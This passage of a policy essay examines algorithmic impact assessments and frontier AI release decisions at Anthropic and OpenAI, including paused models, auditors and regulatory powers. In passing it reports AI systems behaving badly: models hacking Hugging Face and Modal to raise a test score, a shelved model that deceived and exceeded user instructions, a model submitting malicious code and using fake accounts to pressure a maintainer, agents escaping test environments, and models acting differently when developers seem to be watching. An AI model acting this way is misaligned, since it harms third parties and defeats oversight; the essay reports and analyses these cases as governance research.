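Mobile Fortify is the clearest case here of use without an assessment. ICE had no completed assessment to cite during those months, so this is not yet a case of an assessment making the use look legitimate. By the time an assessment is finished, agents will be using the app routinely, so a finding against it would be hard to act on.

### Canada's questionnaire and a project held at pilot stage

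Canada has required assessments of automated decisions in government for longer than New York or the White House has. Since 2019, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they put a system into production. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. The score sets the system's impact level, which determines which further safeguards the department must adopt.

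Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, which wrote the rule. Many more have followed, including some from the national police. But nobody appears to have published a count of projects that departments changed or dropped because of an assessment, and without one we cannot tell whether the questionnaire affects what gets built.

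The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of software that sorts employment insurance cases. In one answer, the department had to explain how it would keep the system within its stated purpose. It began by saying that it would follow the Treasury Board's rules, which require a rigorous approval process. The assessment is part of that process, so the department was citing the process as evidence of a safeguard that the process was supposed to check.

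An internal review can have more effect when someone has the authority to hold a project back. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), who worked on AI for an education department, describe such a review in *Beyond Model Readiness*. It covered a large public school system's software, which analyses children's speech for signs of learning difficulties. Before allowing the software beyond a limited pilot, reviewers wanted restrictions on who could see the risk scores, ways to avoid stigmatizing labels, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. The software remained in the pilot while the team worked on these and other conditions. Data shortages and coordination problems also slowed the project, so the review only partly explains the delay. The reviewers' conditions dealt more with how schools would use the scores than with whether they should score children at all.

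### What critics gain from published assessments

Defenders of assessment laws can reply that even a poor assessment gives critics evidence they would otherwise lack. The studies in this section support that reply. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the ACLU, could expose the random scores and missing data only because employers had published their audits. Their work and Cornell's then gave the city and the Comptroller the names of companies to examine. Just Security used DHS's published inventory to challenge the department's claim that a border surveillance tool did not affect people's rights. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), an immigration lawyer in Canada says he reads the assessments to understand the systems that influence decisions about his clients.

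This benefit is real and can exist even when the assessment changed nothing inside the organisation, but it mostly reaches people with time and expertise. Even the trained Cornell students often failed to find an audit within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits contained enough explanation for a job seeker to decide whether to apply.

The benefit also depends on organisations publishing unfavourable results and leaving them online. New York employers can avoid publishing by deciding that the law does not cover them, and some replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. DHS deleted entries after downgrading a system. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep old versions available, which would make such changes visible.

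Journalists at 404 Media had revealed the Mobile Fortify app before DHS listed it in its inventory. The inventory gave critics the government's own record that agents were using the app without a finished impact assessment or any way to appeal.

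## Release decisions for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models mostly write their own assessment rules, unlike New York's employers and US federal agencies, which have to follow rules written by others. The developers choose which dangers to test for, decide how much danger is acceptable and judge whether their model has passed. California and the EU now expect the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but the developers still set most of the thresholds.

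### How a developer decides

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses a new model. Staff run automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers. They also consider other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations. The company then decides whether the model has reached a higher risk tier. It treats test scores as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

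When a model enters a higher tier, OpenAI adds safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and can still release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it holds the model back until further safeguards have reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

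At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the safety framework, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final release decision. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they normally inform the board only after deciding. They also inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

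Developers usually release each major model with a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that covers all its public models and some internal ones.

The people who decide whether to release a frontier model have full authority to refuse, and they know far more about the model than an ethics board knows about a study. But they are not independent, because their company earns money if they approve the release.

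Release decisions also rely on judgment more than the word "threshold" implies. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Despite its conclusion, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### The promise to pause

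The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to meeting the industry standard if rivals ignore it.

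Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of AI development and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. But every developer can use this argument, including careless ones. Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds a 0.5% chance of disaster. Each can truthfully say it adds little risk, but the combined chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

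The policy partly protects against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also commits to delaying the most capable kind of model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

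OpenAI loosened its release rules in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The revised rules allow OpenAI to release riskier models if they have enough safeguards, and to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

Both companies can still refuse to release a model, and Anthropic has clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But outsiders can no longer point to a fixed rule that obliges Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

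### What the frameworks cover

| Matter | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Three risk tiers |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Three risk tiers |
| AI that sabotages its developer or escapes control | One threshold | Three risk tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Election interference and other manipulation | No threshold | A risk category, handled mainly after release |
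| Surveillance | No threshold | No category |
| Conventional and autonomous weapons | Mentions weapons research but does not currently test for it | No category |
| Replacing workers | Counts only AI researchers, as a sign of faster progress | No category |

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A government could use a model to read millions of private messages without causing such an incident. The framework mentions political manipulation, but OpenAI thinks monitoring after release deals with most of it better than testing beforehand.

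A safety framework may assess a contested use of AI, such as replacing workers, for different reasons than its critics do. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic worries that AI progress would then become dangerously fast. The threshold does not take into account job losses, either at Anthropic or elsewhere.

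The policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether its models' benefits to the world in general justify their catastrophic risks. Faster medical research can therefore count in favour of a release, but Anthropic does not have to count unemployment against it. The Common Rule's limit on long-range effects creates a similar imbalance for ethics boards.

This narrow scope is defensible, because few people would want a developer's safety team to decide whether companies may replace call-centre staff with software. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its research on social effects and its Usage Policy, the rules that customers must follow. The developer therefore controls contested uses mainly through its terms with each customer, which it can change or waive without repeating any tests.

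### Models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

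Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Ethics boards usually do something similar when they ask for changes and then approve.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of hacking. A developer can evidently hold back a model because of a danger its framework does not list. It could also hold one back over surveillance, but no known case of a developer holding back a model involved a use that people would dispute even if the model worked safely.

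OpenAI faced a similar danger in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

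Other OpenAI models had already broken into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and that the largest planned run is still on hold. It also reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking.

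GPT-6 Astra launched in September, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. The new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

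This is the clearest refusal so far. OpenAI had set a release date for a model that was expected to outperform the one it was selling, and it gave up the release because of test results. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost less by refusing than a company with nothing else to sell would have. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

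Anthropic intervened at an earlier stage that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first and normally the longest stage of building a model. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment, not to any incident. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

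Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, saw less benefit in the delay, which they estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which may cost it more because it directly affects what the company can sell.

| Decision | Stated reason | What followed |
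|---|---|---|
| April 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Public release of a same-class model in June, with safeguards |
| August 2026: OpenAI pauses some training and some work on Astra | Possible critical hacking ability, and the Hugging Face breach | GPT-6 Astra launched in September |
| September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and going beyond instructions | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
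| November 2026: Anthropic delays pretraining | Higher standard of security and alignment | Pretraining due to start in January |
| November 2026: Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Weak filters against misuse | No end date announced |

### Decisions that outsiders never hear about

The developer made the decision in all five cases, and outsiders know about them only because the developer or a journalist disclosed them. OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Developers may have quietly dropped other models, and may have released others over the objections of their safety staff.

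Nobody can calculate a reliable refusal rate from such a record. In September 2026 OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models and shelved one, so it refused a quarter of the models known to have been considered for release that month. That is far higher than the rate at any ethics board with reliable figures, but choosing another month would give a rate of zero.

Developers also have a reason to publicise their caution. Fortune (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now appear to compete over which is more attentive to safety, while trying not to fall so far behind that they lose customers. That competition can produce real restraint, and Amodei hopes it will. It also means the refusals that become public are more likely to be ones that make a company look good.

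A company can still use a model that it decides not to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so release approval would have come too late to prevent it. This is one reason OpenAI now applies some of its strictest controls during training.

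### Who outside the company can stop a release

The US and UK governments both have institutes that test frontier models, but neither can veto a release. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute can publish damaging findings. Its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A company may change its model in response to such a report, but the institute cannot require it to.

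The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are separate from the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems.

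The Commission can intervene, but a developer does not need its permission before releasing a model, so this is not an approval regime like the FDA's. The power to intervene could still deter a developer if the threat is credible. Its first test may come soon. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law.

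The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

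The companies later agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors could therefore begin before a company has finished writing the standards they are supposed to check. The published commitments do not let auditors block a release.

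The audits could still be useful, because a company that ignored a public warning from its auditor would have trouble explaining itself to a court or a customer if the model then caused harm. But that depends on whether the findings are published and what the auditor is allowed to examine. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

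### Proposals for a government veto

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If a developer had to satisfy a third party before release, the third party would have a veto.

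Amodei's November outline for a federal law covers risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the pace of development. He would leave states free to go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing the use of compliance as a legal shield, so he disagrees with supporters of safe harbours for verified systems.

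A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Trump, by contrast, told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These positions leave little room for agreement on a licensing agency, and Congress has not created one.

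A veto would move the decision away from people whose company profits from a release. It would also create the kind of deterrence that Carpenter found in drug approval. The main practical objection is that reviews could be too slow. OpenAI released a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of shelving it, and an agency that took a year over each model would be reviewing products that developers had already replaced. The agency would also need staff who understand the models as well as the developers do.

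As with the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, none of this would bring contested uses into the review unless legislators wrote them in.

### Evaluators' access, money and independence

Outside evaluators know only what developers let them see. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies, with access similar to what the company's own risk teams have and a right to publish. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators.

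For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed experts who doubted the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argued that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But auditors who work beside employees and join them for drinks may find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Klitzman found a similar problem on review boards.

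Evaluators may miss important problems if they work from outside the developer, but working inside it may make them reluctant to report what they find. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, as might requiring someone other than the developer to appoint them.

Under the plan, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from what evaluators publish, but could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thought any such right to remove material would make the plan fail. That seems too strong, because publishing a working attack method would be reckless. A better test is whether the evaluator can tell the public that the company removed something important. Anthropic's policy on external reviews of its Risk Reports passes this test, because the company asks reviewers to comment publicly on the redactions.

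The same policy has weaker rules on when these reviews happen. Anthropic must obtain one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has that ability. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after executives have approved the release. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

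Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers would satisfy the literal wording, although losing those clients would probably ruin it.

Each year, another outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. The company's 2024 review of its own compliance found that staff had finished some tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A late test is easy for an auditor to notice and usually harmless, while a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Power's theory of auditing predicts that auditors will be better at finding late tests than weak ones.

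Even an independent evaluator with full access may get different answers from a model depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for testing because employees of AI companies run many of the tests. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

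### Two readings of a passed test

This record can be read as favourable to pre-deployment evaluation. Tests led OpenAI to shelve a model it had planned to sell, and Anthropic to keep one of its own from the public for two months. OpenAI accepted large costs and delays. Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations adopt safety structures and carry on as before does not fit these cases well, although it may fit undisclosed ones.

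A safety pass could mislead the public about what was assessed. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra indicates that OpenAI judged the remaining risks acceptable with its safeguards in place. It does not show whether an employer should use the model to replace staff, or whether a police force should use it to search people's messages. If people hear only that the model passed its safety tests, some will probably assume that somebody considered such questions, though no experiment has measured how many do.

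Both readings can be right, and the first may even strengthen the second if occasional refusals make approvals more acceptable, as Luhmann's account implies. Now that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, people have better reason to trust its tests for deception, but no more reason than before to think that the company examined how customers would use the next model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

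Anthropic and the US government argued about contested uses of AI, but not as part of a safety evaluation. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security.

The dispute over contract terms moved to the courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the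 full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Better test results could not have resolved the two sides' disagreement about surveillance, even if they had shown that the model never deceived its users and refused every request about pathogens. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with a policy on catastrophic risk. The courts ruled on the government's power to exclude a supplier and on the company's right to speak, but they did not decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance.

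Anthropic's refusal was at least public, and it addressed the uses themselves. It was also expensive, and a government refused by one supplier can turn to another. Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably object that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country, though that objection would be stronger if Congress had set clear limits on these uses.

The dispute also complicates the case for a government veto over releases. A government that punished a company for insisting on limits to surveillance might use a veto to delay the company's next model until it dropped those limits. Legislators could reduce this danger by restricting the agency to listed grounds for refusal and allowing developers to appeal. But if the list contained only catastrophic risks, the agency could not refuse a release over concerns about surveillance.
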